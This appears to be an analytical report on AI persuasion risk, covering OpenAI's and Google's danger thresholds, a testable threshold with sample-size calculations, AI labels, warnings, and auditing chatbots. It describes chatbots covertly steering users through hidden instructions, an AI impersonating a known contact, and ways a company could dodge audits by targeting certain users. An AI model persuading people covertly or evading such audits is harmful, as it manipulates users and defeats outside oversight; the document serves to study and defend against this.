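Some AI companies have tried to decide in advance how persuasive a model would have to be before they held it back. Such a danger threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. That requires specifying the same details as measuring a swayable share does: the population, the issue, what counts as changing position, the kind of contact, and how long after the contact to check for a change.

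### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that remained critical. The levels depended on what kind of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation, is rare because it takes people a lot of work.

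| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's concern | Could an experiment show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are everywhere | Yes |
| Medium | Persuade as well as a typical op-ed or a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce | Yes |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Only if someone defines the term |
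| Critical | Get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets | Hardly |

None of the levels specifies a population, an issue or a duration. The Medium level is still testable, because researchers can fill in those details and compare a chatbot with ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues made roughly that comparison between AI and online workers, and found AI far more persuasive. OpenAI's ratings relied partly on its ChangeMyView test, which measured how persuasive texts seemed.

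The high level, which would have blocked a release, is defined much more vaguely. If a country-wide change agent is someone like a famous politician or activist, much of their influence comes from their reputation and audience, so comparing a chatbot with one of their speeches would leave out most of what makes them influential. An AI that beats coached debaters is clearly above medium, but nobody could tell from the definition whether it is high.

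The critical level does refer to a share of people, but "almost anyone" could mean 90 percent or 99.9 percent. Testing it directly would mean persuading people to harm themselves, which no ethics committee should allow. A model could be dangerous long before it reached this level, since the 2024 result in Wisconsin would have changed if 0.43 percent of voters had switched sides.

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

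### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level for persuasion by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

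OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping the persuasion category. It said persuasion didn't fit the criteria of the framework, which covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: rules on how models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

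The definition of severe harm can't explain the change by itself, because the 2023 version had a very similar one. The new version did add criteria for deciding which risks to track, and OpenAI didn't explain which of them persuasion fails. Most of them could go either way:

- There must be a plausible path to severe harm. A false report could start a riot or a war, but other things would have to go wrong too.
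- Tests must closely track the potential for that harm. Experiments can measure changes of opinion fairly well, but not the deaths that might follow.
- The harm must be impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost. Propaganda is old, but holding thousands of conversations at a few cents each is new.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Most changed opinions fade within months, but an election result usually stands for years.

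Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the framework's list of risks that need more research, but it didn't put persuasion on that list.

The replacement rules are hard to enforce through the model alone. OpenAI forbids using its products to manipulate political views, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 argued for whatever position Chen, Kalla and Le assigned them. An openly persuasive research chat may not count as manipulation, but a campaign could give the models the same instructions, and OpenAI would have to catch the campaign afterwards.

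The framework may soon change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting it after an unreleased model broke into another AI company's systems and OpenAI's Astra model neared the critical level for cyberattacks. Neither reason involves persuasion. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

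### The EU code and Google's threshold

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, has put the subject back on OpenAI's list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers of the most powerful models always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards until it is. The code therefore leaves companies much of the decision about how much risk to accept. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes discussions about how to test for manipulation in realistic settings, such as chatbots, other companies' apps and AI agents.

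OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to the EU code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. It sets three tiers of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, so persuasion is still missing from the company's main safety policy.

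OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better here than testing beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because the harm depends heavily on who publishes a text and how many people see it. But monitoring doesn't measure how many people change their minds. It also misses operations that use other companies' models, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI is steering its own users.

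Google does have a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses it if talking to the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to document its case that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google calls this threshold exploratory too.

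This wording is better than OpenAI's in some ways. It specifies contact with the model itself, and Google says it measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. But the wording doesn't identify the high-stakes situations, name a population or say how large and lasting a "substantial" change must be. If Google filled in those details, an experiment could show whether a model changes beliefs that much. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company as saying its tests include human participants. No experiment could ethically show that severe harm follows, so assessing that harm will always depend on judgment.

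For now, Google mostly makes that judgment itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not specifying when or how outside experts would take part. Google can also treat a model as adding little risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. Since a model that runs on a laptop can be as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024, this exception could apply widely. The framework's latest version added earlier warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

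### A threshold that an experiment could test

Linch offers a scale of persuasive ability that starts at the median person and rises to the median professional, the best humans, and then superhuman persuasion. The scale is easier to picture than Google's wording, but a government can't work out from a rank among persuaders how many people would change position.

A danger threshold can be stated as the share of people an AI persuades. For example, a hypothetical threshold would be crossed if a single ten-minute overt conversation with the AI moved a net 5 percent of American adults from not supporting a named policy to supporting it, compared with a neutral chat and measured a month later.

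The number of participants needed depends on how far the true share, s, is from the threshold, t. If about half of people support the policy and the two groups are the same size, the total is roughly

N = 7.85 / (s − t)²

with both shares as decimals. This gives an 80 percent chance that the whole 95 percent confidence interval will lie above the threshold. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the usual statistical values for those two percentages.)

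If the true share is 8 percent, a study needs about 1,200 people to show that the chatbot persuades anyone at all, because the share is 8 points from zero. It needs about 8,700 to show that the share is above the 5 percent threshold, which is only 3 points away. If the true share were 6 percent, just 1 point above the threshold, the study would need about 78,500.

Researchers may need fewer participants if they know people's earlier opinions. Velez and colleagues knew these opinions, and their ballot-style estimate from 2,566 people had a standard error (a measure of random error) of 1.36 points. With the same precision per person, about 4,100 people would be enough for the 8 percent case. If a third dropped out during the month, researchers would have to start with about 6,200. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, the conversations would cost about $15,000,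 plus payments for the second survey. Researchers would still have to adjust the result for the differences between paid participants and American adults.

The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a company tests only 500 people without using their earlier answers and measures a share of 8 percent. The confidence interval runs from below zero to about 17 percent, so the company can say that nobody has proved its model exceeds the threshold. A stricter rule would treat the model as above the threshold unless the whole interval is below 5 percent. OpenAI reports that it already does something similar for other risks when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

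Statistics can't determine whether 5 percent is the right threshold. A threshold that low might flag ordinary campaigning, since the teacher's video that Chen and colleagues tested still had an effect of about 5 points after a month. Stealth persuasion can reach many more people, so it would need a much lower threshold, which would be very expensive to test. A trial as precise as the one by Velez and colleagues would need about 37,000 people to show that a 1-point stealth effect is above zero.

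### Labelling messages as AI-written

Companies as well as regulators support labels. OpenAI backs an EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content and says people should know whether AI created or edited what they see online.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that identified itself as an AI or to one that claimed to be human. Right after the conversation, the difference in persuasion between the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. The total persuasive effect was 0.363 points, and the margin of error leaves room for the AI label to reduce it by up to about 18 percent. Five weeks later the difference was 0.018 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about two-fifths. Chen and colleagues cite three other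 studies from 2025 in which labels also had little effect.

The test would have missed an effect if many people didn't believe the chatbot that claimed to be human, since both groups would then have thought they were talking to an AI. Labels might also matter more when an AI impersonates someone the recipient knows, as in the operation against the Iranian activist. Many of his contacts would presumably have stopped talking if the AI had been labeled.

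A dishonest operator won't label its messages. If most honest companies label theirs, readers may start to assume that unlabelled messages come from people, which would help the dishonest operator. Labels probably do little damage to trust in accurate information, though, because the same experiment suggests that people believe labelled arguments about as much as unlabelled ones.

### Teaching people about AI persuasion

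A short warning about AI's ability to persuade had a much larger measured effect, cutting opinion change by about half in the September 2026 paper by Orchinik and Rand.

The warning may have blocked more than half of the persuasion, because opinions also drift on their own. Suppose opinions move 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, but 2 points of the movement in each case would have happened anyway. The warning then cuts persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds. But the measured cut could also overstate the warning's effect, because people who have just read that AI is good at changing minds may not want to admit that it changed theirs.

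Such a warning is also easier to deliver in an experiment than in ordinary life. A public campaign might reach people months before they encounter a persuasive chatbot, and people would soon click past a notice that appeared in every chat. An operator running its own chatbot wouldn't show a warning.

The most serious objection to warnings is that they may make people resist true information too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a partisan warning about ChatGPT's bias weakened its correction of economic misconceptions by 28 percent. If a warning reduces all persuasion equally, and true and false beliefs matter equally, it does more good than harm only when more than half of the persuasion it blocks is misleading. A warning about a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories would do mostly harm.

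A better lesson would help people resist false claims more than true ones. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign who gets the lesson and who talks to an accurate or inaccurate chatbot, then compare how much the lesson reduces each chatbot's persuasiveness.

### Auditing a chatbot's answers

Users barely noticed the stealth arguments about basic income, so outsiders may have to look for hidden instructions. An auditor can send a chatbot the same messages every week and check whether a subject or point of view starts to appear more often in its replies. This protects people only indirectly, by making a company that steers its users more likely to get caught.

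The stealth trial suggests how much work that would take. With the hidden instruction, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. If an ordinary version does so in 0.5 percent, an auditor who runs 400 everyday conversations before the instruction is added and 400 afterwards would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This is far less work than surveying thousands of people, and an auditor who already suspected the instruction concerned basic income could ask about lost jobs and need fewer conversations.

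A company could make this harder by giving the instruction only to users in one state, or only to accounts with a long history, which an auditor's new accounts wouldn't have. It could also remove the clumsiest arguments. Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each mention of basic income seemed natural, and dropped a reply's closing paragraph if the mention there seemed forced.

Auditors can also raise false alarms. Answers change when the news changes or when a company updates its model, and an auditor who tracks hundreds of subjects will find some large shifts by chance. Comparing several companies' chatbots helps identify changes caused by news, which should affect all of them. But a change in only one chatbot may be the correction of an earlier mistake. If auditors publicised every such change as possible manipulation, they could lead people to distrust a chatbot for becoming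 more accurate. They should therefore check whether the new answers are true and, if the change looks suspicious, randomly assign people to read either the old or the new answers and see whether the two groups' opinions differ.
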